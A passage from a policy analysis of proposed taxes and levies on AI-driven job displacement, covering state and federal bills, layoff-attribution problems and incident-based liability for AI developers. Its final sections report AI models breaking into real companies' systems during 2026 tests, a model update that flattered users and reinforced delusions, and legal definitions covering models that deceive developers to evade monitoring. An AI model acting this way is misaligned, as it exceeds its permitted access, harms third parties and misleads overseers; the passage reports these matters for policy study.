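The threshold also jumps between size groups, so a company with 1,000 employees owes the surcharge after displacing 100 of them, while one with 1,001 could displace 249 and owe nothing. The text doesn't set a date for counting the workforce or a period over which to count displaced workers. It also has no rule for combining displacement at related companies, so a corporate group might be able to spread its cuts across subsidiaries. An employer that doesn't replace people who resign wouldn't owe anything, because it hasn't dismissed anyone.

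In other ways the bill is very broad. It covers any system that uses algorithms, computational models or robots to "automate, support, or replace human labor," which could include ordinary accounting software. A second surcharge, also 2 percent of the business income base, would apply to corporations that use AI to search or analyze databases. The bank would probably owe that $10 million even if it never displaced a worker.

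Employers with more than 100 people would also have to assess each AI system before using it, and again at least every two years. The assessment must estimate how many employees AI has displaced and how many more it is likely to displace. These estimates could help the state enforce the surcharge, but they would come from the employers that might have to pay it.

State officials could waive the displacement surcharge for businesses facing a labor shortage, for those that need automation to produce farm goods, and for small businesses that need it to survive. The last waiver may cover almost no businesses. If "small" means 100 or fewer employees, as it does elsewhere in the bill, only a company with exactly 100 employees could both owe the surcharge and qualify for the waiver.

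The money would go to retraining, workforce programs or the state's unemployment insurance fund. An employer would get no credit for the higher unemployment tax it already pays after a layoff, so the state could charge it twice for part of the same cost.

Senators planned to start the surcharges on January 1, 2026, but the Senate amended the bill and sent it back to the Labor Committee. The legislative session closes at the end of the year.

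### A price for each job

Mississippi's HB 1810 would charge employers with more than 50 employees up to $10,000 for each position they displace with AI, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. At the full $10,000, it would treat the bank very differently from New York's bill:

| Jobs displaced | New York displacement surcharge | Mississippi charge | Cost of one more job in New York | Cost of one more job in Mississippi |
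|---|---|---|---|---|
| 249 | $0 | $2.49 million | $10 million | $10,000 |
| 250 | $10 million | $2.5 million | $0 | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | $10 million | $10 million | $0 | $10,000 |
| 2,500 | $10 million | $25 million | $0 | $10,000 |

A charge per job gives the bank the same incentive to keep each worker, from the first to the 2,500th. It is also closer to the public cost of a layoff, which is about $8,800 in benefits and lost tax if the worker is unemployed for six months (see the previous section). But the bank would still save $32,000 in the first year on each job it automated, so the charge would mainly affect jobs where AI saves little money.

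Another New York bill, A3719, would also tax employers that displace workers because of AI. MultiState reports that neither A3719 nor the Mississippi bill made significant progress in 2026.

A New Jersey bill, A5316/S4458, would instead reward employers that use AI and maintain their headcount, with a tax credit of up to $750,000. A tax office can check headcount without deciding why any particular job disappeared. But the credit would also go to employers that never intended to cut jobs, and the bank could save more than the maximum credit in a year by automating 18 jobs. The bill would also give people displaced by AI another 26 weeks of unemployment benefits.

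### A federal tax that rises with unemployment

Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, on August 6, 2026. It would tax companies that develop large AI models or sell access to them. The House referred the bill to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

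A company would pay either 2 percent of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliated companies, whichever is larger. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes these as the starting rates, which apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent. Both rates rise when unemployment exceeds 5 percent. PRIA's online summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, identifies the trigger as the U-4 rate, a government measure that adds discouraged workers, who want a job but have given up looking, to the usual unemployment count.

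Suppose a developer has $10 billion in AI revenue and processes tokens worth the same amount. The token calculation gives $200 million and the revenue calculation gives $300 million, so the developer pays $300 million. The token calculation determines the payment only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. For example, a developer that gave away most of its service might have $1 billion in revenue but process tokens worth $4 billion. It would pay $80 million instead of $30 million.

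All the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would fund jobs in areas such as child care, housing and infrastructure. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, an opinion article from May, Casar (2026) also hopes that a tax on AI will slow job losses, because employers now pay tax on wages but not on AI.

At the starting rates, this effect would probably be small. If the employer in the earlier example pays an AI company $18,000 to do a $60,000 job, and the AI company passes on the whole tax, the employer pays another $540 and still saves $41,460. But the tax could change the employer's decision when AI saves almost nothing. In the earlier example of "so-so automation," where software saved a company $2 on a $100 task, a 3 percent tax would wipe out the saving.

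### Why a national trigger is not experience rating

Suppose one developer sells software that replaces call-center workers and another sells software that helps nurses with their notes. If each has $1 billion in revenue and the revenue calculation applies, each pays $30 million. If unemployment rises to 8 percent, both pay the same higher rate.

Neither can do much about the unemployment rate. The American labor force has roughly 170 million people, so if a developer redesigned its products and prevented 100,000 job losses, unemployment would fall by about 0.06 percentage points. If, for example, the tax rate rose by half a point for each point of unemployment above 5 percent, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would save about $3 million a year in tax, or $30 for each job. If it had to give up $18,000 in sales to prevent each loss, it would have no financial reason to do so. Its competitors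 would get the same tax cut without changing anything.

A developer can lower its bill by selling less AI, but the tax falls by the same amount whether or not the lost customer would have laid people off. This resembles the second layer of nuclear insurance, where one operator's care benefits all the others. An experience-rated levy would instead charge the call-center developer more than the other developer if the call-center product had displaced more people.

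The trigger is also a poor measure of displacement. An oil shock could raise unemployment, and AI companies would pay more for job losses they hadn't caused. AI could also push people into worse jobs or early retirement without raising the unemployment rate much. This matters less for Casar's first purpose, paying for public jobs, since people need work whatever caused the unemployment. Casar compares the tax with the Universal Service Fund, which adjusts a fee on telephone companies every quarter to raise the money it needs.

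Unlike the American unemployment tax, which also rises after a slump, a tax on AI shouldn't directly discourage hiring, because it makes workers cheaper compared with AI. It could still raise costs for businesses that are already struggling.

### The other federal proposals

Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on September 24, 2026. The bill would tax the largest technology companies on AI and digital advertising to pay for worker programs and higher unemployment benefits, according to *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (Bramwell, 2026).

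Senator Ron Wyden has released a draft tax on data center operators. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes it alongside a separate bill that would pay "Transition Wages" to workers who retrain after AI displaces them. Senator Bernie Sanders wants large AI companies to hand half their stock to a public fund. The four federal proposals compare as follows:

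| Proposal | Who pays | What the charge depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar, H.R. 10044 | Companies that develop large AI models or sell access to them | Token value or AI revenue, at a rate that rises with national unemployment | Introduced August 2026 |
| Kelly, Make AI Work for Americans Act | The largest technology companies | Computational processing and digital advertising | Introduced September 2026 |
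| Wyden, data center tax | Operators of US data centers | Gross receipts, meaning revenue before costs | Draft text October 2026 |
| Sanders, S. 4825 | Companies with over $200 million in receipts from AI businesses | A one-time tax of 50 percent, paid in stock | Proposed June 2026 |

None of these proposals ties a developer's rate to its record of displacing jobs. The state bills that do consider a company's record charge the employer that uses the AI. One reason may be that an employer knows whom it dismissed, while a developer often doesn't know what happened to its customers' staff. Even when an employer admits that it replaced people with AI, officials would have to find out whose model it used before they could charge the developer.

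The Casar bill has a different rule for open-weight models, which companies can download and run on their own computers. The company using the model would pay the tax, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Without this rule, an employer could avoid the tax by switching from a paid service to a free model. But the government would have to determine why the employer was using the model. A hospital might use one system both to shorten waiting times and to avoid hiring more receptionists. The tax rate would still depend on national unemployment, not on how many jobs that employer had cut.

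### Whether to tax AI use or profits

Casar argues that a tax on AI use responds more directly to job losses than a tax on profits. Employers may lay off workers years before AI companies make money, and a technology company's profits may have nothing to do with AI. Some technology executives also support taxing AI use. Osmonbekov reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use, and that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, was willing to pay 10 percent on tokens.

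The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects to Wyden's tax because taxes on revenue fall hardest on companies with low profit margins. A 3 percent tax, for example, would take 7.5 percent of the profit of a company that makes $40 on every $100 of sales, but all the profit of one that makes $3. Wyden expects the tax to fall mainly on the biggest data center companies, but if those are also the most profitable, smaller competitors may find it harder to pay. The same objection applies to the revenue part of Casar's tax.

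This disagreement is partly about what the tax is for. A tax meant to share the gains from AI can reasonably wait for profits, but one meant to discourage companies from replacing workers has to raise the price of AI even when its developer is losing money. In *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Leddy reports that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution expect an AI tax to slow adoption but do "far less than its supporters hope." They would tax income from capital more heavily in general. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, thinks a new tax is necessary because the corporate income tax already fails to reach large multinational companies.

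Measuring AI use is difficult too. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asks how a tax office could identify one token when software can divide and rearrange data in endless ways. Casar's bill partly avoids this problem by taxing the tokens' value. If a developer split every token in two, each half would be worth half as much and the tax would stay the same. Casar told The New York Times that the bill also counts revenue to stop companies from gaming the definition of a token, according to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*. But free tokens have no sale price, so someone would have to estimate their value.

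Kelly's bill taxes "computational processing" and defines one unit as 10 kilobytes of data, which the tax columnist Andrew Leahey calls one of the bill's "odd choices" (Leahey 2026). If the tax counted only the data that went in, a three-megabyte photograph would be about 300 units and a contract of some 1,600 words would be one. Yet checking the contract might replace an hour of a lawyer's work, while sorting the photograph might replace a few seconds of anyone's.

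The union leaders, civil rights leaders and former officials quoted in Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) care more about who pays. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, likes that the industry would pay for the programs, so that the cost "doesn't fall on workers alone." How much the industry would really pay depends on how much of the tax companies pass on to customers. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation expects consumers to end up paying an AI tax.

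Other critics worry that AI businesses will move abroad. The Tax Foundation makes this argument about the plan to end data centers' tax breaks, since data centers in other countries wouldn't lose anything. Wyden's excise tax has the same weakness because it applies only to data centers in the United States. A tax on sales to American customers would be harder to escape by moving the computers, provided it also covered foreign sellers. Casar responds to the related worry about competition with China by rejecting a "race to the bottom." He also sees slower adoption as partly a benefit because it would give workers more time to adapt.

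Opponents are also trying to prevent such taxes in the states. *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, a model bill from ALEC, a conservative network of state legislators, targets taxes that apply to AI but not to comparable technology. A state that adopted it would probably have trouble passing a charge like Mississippi's. New York's displacement surcharge might be easier to defend, because it covers almost any software or machine that replaces a worker.

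## New York's layoff notices and the problem of attributing job losses to AI

A charge on jobs lost to AI needs a count of those jobs. In March 2025, New York began asking employers, on the notice they file before a mass layoff, whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. By the end of January 2026, more than 160 companies had filed notices, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. None had answered yes, according to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026).

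In May, National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reported that this was still true. It put the number of companies at more than 160, a count that may not include many of the spring's notices. Nobody seems to have published a later one.

Employers blame AI much more often in public. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counted 20,992 job cuts attributed to AI in November 2026, or 28 percent of all cuts US employers announced that month. From January to November it counted 142,393, about 21 percent of the total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

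### What each source counts

New York requires companies with at least 50 employees to give notice of layoffs of as few as 25 people, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*. An employer that ticks the box must also name the technology.

Challenger counts planned job cuts nationwide and records employers' stated reasons without verifying them. Some of these cuts are years away and may never happen. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and named AI among the reasons.

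Challenger's count of job cuts attributed to AI also varies widely from month to month. It was 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI's ability to replace workers can't have grown 16-fold between October and November, so a few large announcements probably account for much of the total.

Employers filed most of the New York notices in 2025, so comparing New York's zero with November's 28 percent is unfair. In the first 11 months of 2025, employers announced 1,170,821 job cuts and attributed 54,694 of them, just under 5 percent, to AI (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

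Even so, zero is surprisingly low. If AI had contributed to layoffs at one in 20 of New York's 160 employers, and all of them had answered accurately, the chance that none would have ticked the box is less than one in 3,000. If it had contributed at one in 100, the chance is about one in five. The true share of employers could be that low if a few big companies account for most AI-related cuts. But some employers probably left the box blank when they should have ticked it.

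National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) reports two more counts, a Gallup poll of laid-off workers and a list of layoffs kept by the tracker SkillSyncer. The answer depends heavily on whom one asks:

| Source | Who gives the reason | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| New York notices, from March 2025 | Employers, to a regulator | 0 of more than 160 companies |
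| Gallup, June 2026 | Laid-off workers | 1% named AI as the primary reason |
| Challenger, January to November 2026 | Employers, in announcements | 21% of announced cuts |
| SkillSyncer, to July 2026 | Tracked layoffs that cite a cause | 56% cited AI or automation as a contributing cause |

### Why employers give different answers

New York changed its layoff notice form but not the underlying law. Employers may therefore not know whether they have to answer the question, whether their AI counts as "technological innovation," or whether it must be the only cause of the layoffs or just one of them. An employer that isn't sure risks little by leaving the box blank.

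Ticking the AI checkbox on a layoff notice can embarrass an employer. In Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025), Sarah Rodehorst, the chief executive of a human resources company, said, "There's real reputational risk in explicitly attributing a layoff to AI."

When companies address investors, they can have the opposite incentive, to attribute layoffs to AI. A company that needs fewer people because its technology has improved sounds healthier than one that hired too many or is losing customers. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, told shareholders that AI was the reason for cutting the staff from about 10,000 to fewer than 6,000. Oracle wrote in its annual filing that AI had led to job cuts, but didn't say how many. Its workforce had fallen by about 21,000 that year, so the statement could refer to a few of those jobs or nearly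 all of them.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Andy Challenger's view that the money for eliminated roles is going to AI whether or not AI does the work. If a company lays off 500 people to help pay for data centers, it could truthfully tell investors that AI was the reason and tell New York that automation wasn't.

Employers currently pay nothing for ticking the box, but under Mississippi's proposed charge of up to $10,000 per displaced job, the company with 500 layoffs could save up to $5 million by leaving it blank. Employers already dispute unemployment claims over much smaller sums.

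### What would have happened without AI

Suppose an insurance company has 400 claims handlers. It starts using AI to process claims, loses some customers in the same year, and lays off 100 handlers. It would have laid off 60 of them anyway because it had fewer customers, so AI caused the other 40 layoffs. But nobody can observe how many handlers the company would have laid off without AI, and even the company couldn't say which 40 people would have kept their jobs.

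Legislators have tried several ways of wording the question. New York's AI Labor Information Act, which awaits the governor's decision, asks about jobs lost "in full or in part" because of AI. California's SB 951, now law, applies when AI wholly or substantially causes the displacement, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). An earlier version described by the law firm Ogletree said "in whole or primarily," while the June 2026 version in Thomson Reuters (2026) required AI to be the whole cause. Treating the insurer's layoff as one event, these tests give very different counts:

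| Test | Layoffs counted | Charge at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| In full or in part (New York) | 100 | $1 million |
| Wholly or substantially (California's law) | 0 or 100 | $0 or $1 million |
| In whole or primarily (earlier California version) | 0 | $0 |
| In whole (June 2026 California version) | 0 | $0 |
| Extra layoffs caused by AI | 40 | $400,000 |

A corrective levy should use the figure in the last row, but an employer can only estimate it. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, says most AI tools make workers more productive rather than directly replacing them. If AI lets each handler process 11 percent more claims, 360 people can do the work of 400, even though AI hasn't taken over anyone's job.

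### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

If the insurer were growing, it might buy AI instead of hiring 40 more handlers. It would then dismiss no one and post no vacancies, so the only evidence would be a hiring plan, which the company may never have written down.

A company can also shrink without dismissing anyone. If 15 percent of the 400 handlers leave in a year, the insurer can get down to 360 by filling only 20 of the 60 vacancies. Or it can keep everyone and cut the working week from 40 hours to 36, which removes as much paid work as ending 40 full-time jobs. Neither method would appear in a count of mass layoffs, so a levy on layoffs alone would encourage both. That would protect current workers from dismissal but would not help people looking for work.

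### Layoffs at competitors and suppliers

The employer that lays people off may not be the one using AI. An insurer that uses AI can cut its prices and win customers from a rival that doesn't, and the rival then has to lay people off. If New York asked the rival whether automation had contributed to the layoffs, the rival could reasonably say no.

Layoffs at suppliers are also hard to attribute to AI. When a bank replaces its outside call center with a chatbot, the call center loses the contract and lays off its staff. Employers have given "contract termination" as a reason on New York's notices, and some of those layoffs could be of this kind. To find out, the state would have to ask the former client, which may be in another state and has not laid off anyone itself.

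### Several AI models in one workflow

Even if officials knew that AI had eliminated 40 jobs at an insurer, they would have to divide those losses among developers to set a levy. Suppose the insurer uses one developer's model to read claim documents and another's to draft decisions. The reading model alone would eliminate 10 jobs, while the drafting model alone would eliminate none because people would still have to read the documents. Together they eliminate all 40, including 30 that neither would have eliminated alone.

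Removing the reading model would bring back all 40 jobs, and removing the drafting model would bring back 30. If each developer paid for every job loss that depended on its product, the two would pay for 70 losses, although only 40 jobs disappeared.

One solution, which economists call the Shapley value, is to average the number of jobs each model cuts over the orders in which the insurer could have added the models. The reading model cuts 10 jobs if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, an average of 25. The drafting model cuts none or 30, an average of 15. These shares add up to 40, but calculating them requires knowing how many jobs each model would have cut alone, which the insurer never tried. Dividing the charge in proportion to the amount of text each model processed would be easier, but it would probably put too much on the reading model, since a long file may lead to a one-page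 decision.

### Estimates from employment data

Economists can study employment data instead of relying on employers' explanations. Goldman Sachs's economists compare parts of the economy that use AI to different degrees. They find that higher adoption is associated with weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment, and that the relationship is statistically significant. Lichtenberg reports that they modeled AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June 2026.

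That is about 132,000 jobs a year, or less than 0.1 percent of the American labor force. The monthly equivalent, about 11,000, is close to Challenger's average of roughly 13,000 this year, but the two measure different things. Challenger's total includes cuts that haven't happened yet and leaves out hiring freezes and attrition.

One weakness of the comparison between industries is that computing and publishing firms, which use AI the most, may have been shrinking for other reasons, such as having hired too many people earlier. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data firm Lightcast, says labor data do not show AI replacing workers en masse. Her statement does not rule out an effect as small as Goldman's.

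AI also creates jobs that a levy on displacement would not count. Goldman estimates that construction work exposed to data centers has gained 319,000 jobs since 2022 relative to the broader construction trend, though this work ends when the buildings are finished.

Even with a much better study, a tax office couldn't determine which companies to charge. Suppose the study found that AI had reduced the number of claims handlers nationwide by 5 percent. If the office charged every insurer for 5 percent of its handlers, it would bill companies that use no AI. If it charged each insurer for the handlers it had lost, it would bill those that had cut staff because they lost customers. If it charged insurers according to their AI use, it would bill those that had used AI to expand.

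The study can detect a 5 percent change in staffing because ordinary ups and downs roughly cancel out across thousands of companies, which doesn't happen within a single company. An insurer with 400 claims handlers could easily gain or lose 20 of them, or 5 percent, in a year for reasons unrelated to AI.

### What the disclosure laws would add

New York's AI Labor Information Act would replace guesswork about the checkbox on layoff notices with yearly estimates from employers. The bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), covers businesses with more than 50 employees and all publicly traded companies that do business in the state. They would estimate how many employees had lost their jobs or some of their hours because of AI, how many people they had hired or given more hours because of it, and how many previously filled positions they had decided not to fill.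 These estimates would capture attrition and shorter hours, but not new jobs that a growing company never created.

The legislature passed the bill in June 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul had not acted on it by early September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026), and nobody seems to have reported a decision since. She has until the end of the year. The first reports would be due on March 1, 2027, although Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* (2026) notes that Hochul could negotiate a later date before signing.

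The sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, had earlier proposed taxing companies that replaced workers with AI. She dropped the tax because legislators kept asking where the money would go and there was no clear enough answer.

The reports would be a weak basis for such a tax. A company that didn't file could owe up to $500 a day, but the state could waive the penalty if the company filed within 90 days of a warning. The text sets no separate penalty for a bad estimate. It also doesn't require companies to say whose AI they used, though the labor department could add questions.

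Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law expects the estimates to be inaccurate, unhelpful or both, because companies have no standard way to make them. Frazier suggests that New York work with AI developers to get more timely information about how people use AI, though developers often don't know whom their customers lay off.

California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, adds information about AI to the notices employers must already give before mass layoffs, relocations and closures. It does not change the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period or the penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Because the law itself requires this information, employers will find it harder to treat as optional than New York's checkbox.

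An earlier version would have covered hiring that employers stopped because of AI. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that the notices would have named the company that developed, sold or leased the technology, which is information a levy on developers would need. A separate New York proposal, the automation displacement protection act, would also require employers to identify their AI supplier.

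In November 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the U.S. Labor Department.

### Charging for any decline in employment

A state could also give up on finding the cause and charge employers whenever they shrink. Miller and Pavosevich, who both worked for the US Labor Department, propose this for unemployment insurance. Their index uses 12 quarters of employment figures, which employers already report:

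quarterly change = (this quarter's employment − last quarter's employment) / average employment over the 12 quarters

index = (sum of increases + 2 × sum of decreases) / 12

Decreases count as negative numbers, so a lower index means a higher tax rate. Doubling the decreases prevents a seasonal employer that repeatedly dismisses and rehires people from looking as stable as one that keeps its staff all year.

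For the insurer with 400 handlers, leaving its other staff aside, the index would work like this:

| What happens over three years | Index | Jobs AI replaced at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces 100 handlers in one layoff, halfway through | −4.8% | 100 |
| The insurer uses AI and gradually stops replacing 100 people who leave | −4.8% | 100 |
| The insurer loses customers and lays off 100 handlers, halfway through | −4.8% | 0 |
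| AI does work that would have needed 100 more handlers | 0% | 0 existing jobs, 100 never created |
| AI replaces 100 handlers and the insurer hires 100 salespeople in the same quarter | 0% | 100 |

The index treats attrition like a layoff, so an employer can't lower its rate by waiting for people to leave. Disputing a former worker's claim for benefits doesn't lower the rate either. But the third row shows the drawback of ignoring why jobs were lost, and the fourth shows that the method still doesn't count jobs that were never created. A start-up that used AI and grew from 10 people to 20 would score +5.4 percent, and could get one of the lowest tax rates in the state even if its product had put hundreds of people elsewhere out of work.

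Miller and Pavosevich tested the index on Washington State's employers, using data for the four years to June 2014. They kept the total tax the same and changed only how much each employer paid. Employers accounting for more than half of taxable wages moved up or down by more than ten of the 40 tax classes. Construction companies' average rate fell by 37 percent because they were hiring again after the recession, while retailers' rose by 49 percent. Results like these depend a lot on which years the state uses.

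Employers could also replace well-paid workers with lower-paid ones without affecting the index. Miller and Pavosevich's second version prevents this by using total payroll instead of employment, but wage growth can then offset job losses. If wages rise by 3 percent a year, a company can gradually cut more than 8 percent of its jobs over three years without its payroll falling.

A New York bill, A8936, would rate employers on an "average decline quotient," which measures how far their payroll has fallen over three years. Fiscal Policy Institute's *Bill Memo for Draft Legislation* (2025) explains that the state would rank employers by this measure, sort them into 21 classes and give each class a factor from 0.40 to 1.65:

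tax rate = factor × average benefit cost + solvency surcharge

Suppose benefits cost 1 percent of all wages and the state's fund is empty, so the surcharge is also 1 percent. An employer in the middle class pays 2.00 percent and one in the worst class pays 2.65 percent. If the insurer cuts 100 handlers, keeps 300 at $60,000 each, and moves from the middle to the worst class, it pays $117,000 more a year. The cut saves it $4.2 million a year, at the $42,000 per automated job used in the earlier examples. The charge is too small to change the decision to cut the jobs, even though the bill would tax all wages.

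Ranking, like France's comparison with a median, misses a decline that all employers share. The bill has been in the Assembly's labor committee since January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08936* (2025).

Unemployment insurance can rate employers by the decline in their payrolls without proving that AI caused a job loss, which is a large advantage. A levy on developers can't use the same method, because the insurer's payroll records don't show whether an employer used AI or which developer supplied it.

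## AI incident records and liability insurance for developers

To base a premium on the harm a developer's models cause, an insurer or tax office needs a list of harmful events for each developer. Governments have begun to require incident reports, volunteers collect incidents from the news, and a few insurers sell AI policies that will eventually produce claims. So far, none of these sources provides a usable record for an individual developer.

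### What developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or injury.
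- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

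Deception is the only kind of incident that can be reportable when no one is hurt and no property is damaged, and it isn't reportable if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. If a chatbot gave one patient fatal medical advice, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text published by the New York State Senate defines an incident the same way California's law does. Developers have 72 hours to report one, a shorter deadline than California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large developers will also pay assessments to fund the office that oversees them, so New York will already be collecting money from the companies an AI levy would cover.

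Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines serious incidents more broadly, to include those that kill a single person or do serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents, but Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that much of this information will reach only regulators.

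| Law | Deadline | Who sees the report | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State officials, who may pass it to other authorities | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State officials, who may pass it on | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
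| EU AI Act (most capable general-purpose models) | Without undue delay | Mainly regulators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the American fines, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's 24-hour rule. All these fines punish a company for breaking the rules, for example by not reporting an incident, rather than charging it for the incident itself.

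Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor might find incidents that a developer had missed or hidden.

An insurer couldn't use California's incident reports to rate a developer, because the reports are exempt from public-records requests and the state will publish only anonymous totals. A state agency running a levy could use them, but it would have very few. Suppose a careful developer has a reportable incident once in 20 years on average, and a careless one has incidents three times as often. Over a three-year look-back period, the careful developer has an 86 percent chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 64 percent chance.

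### Incidents in the news

The AI Incident Database collects far more events, including minor ones. Volunteers add incidents from press reports, so the count depends on what journalists cover. Trout and colleagues say that more incidents reach the database when AI gets more attention, but they suspect a much larger effect in the opposite direction, because reporters lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. Public databases also rarely give an incident's cost in dollars, which an insurer needs to distinguish a $200 refund from a $20 million lawsuit.

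A raw count of incidents would also be unfair to large developers. If one company has 500 million users and 20 incidents a year, and another has 10 million users and four incidents, the smaller company has ten times as many incidents per user. Workers' compensation solves this by dividing losses by payroll. An insurer of AI developers has to choose a measure of exposure, such as users, messages or revenue.

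Trout and colleagues tried several combinations of incident and usage data, and the results depend heavily on the choice:

| Incidents | Use | Period | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Change in incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Business spending on AI models | 2023 to 2025 | About 2 times | 25 times | −91% |
| Lawsuits over generative AI | Business spending on AI models | 2023 to 2025 | About 3 times | 25 times | −88% |
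| OpenAI's content-moderation actions and reports | Daily ChatGPT messages | 2024 to 2025 | 5.1 times | 5.8 times | −12.5% |

The last comparison covers only one year, which partly explains its smaller decline. It is also the only one that uses the same company's figures for both incidents and use. Trout and colleagues combine these series with others and find that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent in two years. They caution that the incident data are a weak measure of actual harm. A developer whose rate depended on such figures could argue for years about which ones to use.

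### Whether the developer or the customer caused the harm

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy that did not exist, and the airline had to honor it. The airline bore the loss regardless of who had supplied the software. To put such losses on a developer's record, an investigator would have to establish whether the fault lay in the developer's model or in how the developer's customer used it.

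Suppose a bank's chatbot quotes the wrong interest rate. The model may have generated the wrong number, or the bank may have given it an old price list. To find the cause, Trout and colleagues suggest running the same question through the model without the bank's own software, then checking the bank's instructions, documents and any additional training. They write that the cause is often impossible to determine without detailed logs. Few claims would be large enough to justify this work, so a levy would need a cheaper rule for dividing the blame.

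A single mistake by a developer can also harm many customers at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80 percent of the AI models that businesses buy access to. In 2025 OpenAI made one of its models more agreeable and reversed the change a week later, after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. A levy's rules would have to specify whether an update like that counts as one incident or thousands. Insurers fought over a similar question after the September 11 attacks, when billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two.

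### The break-ins during testing in 2026

In 2026, three developers acknowledged that their models had entered real companies' computer systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 and reviewed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). British government testers reported another case. Meta confirmed a break-in at one company, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed break-ins at three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

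Apparently, none of Anthropic's four incidents met California's definition. They caused no known deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The same is probably true of the incidents at Meta and Google. Under a levy based on California's reports, all three companies could therefore have had clean records even though their models broke into other firms that year.

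If a levy instead charged $10 million for every incident a developer disclosed, Anthropic would owe $40 million and Meta $10 million. Google would owe $10 million if its three break-ins counted as one incident and $30 million if they counted separately. A developer that had never checked its test records would owe nothing.

Anthropic's higher total might mean that its models are more dangerous, that it ran more tests or that it looked harder for problems. The counts alone don't show which explanation is right. Dividing by the number of users wouldn't help, because the break-ins happened during tests, not customer use. Whoever sets the levy would need to know how many comparable tests each company had run.

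### How a charge per incident discourages looking

Suppose two developers each have ten break-ins during tests. One reviews almost all its records, then finds and reports eight. The other checks only a few records, then finds and reports one. If each reported incident costs $10 million, the thorough developer pays $80 million and the careless one pays $10 million.

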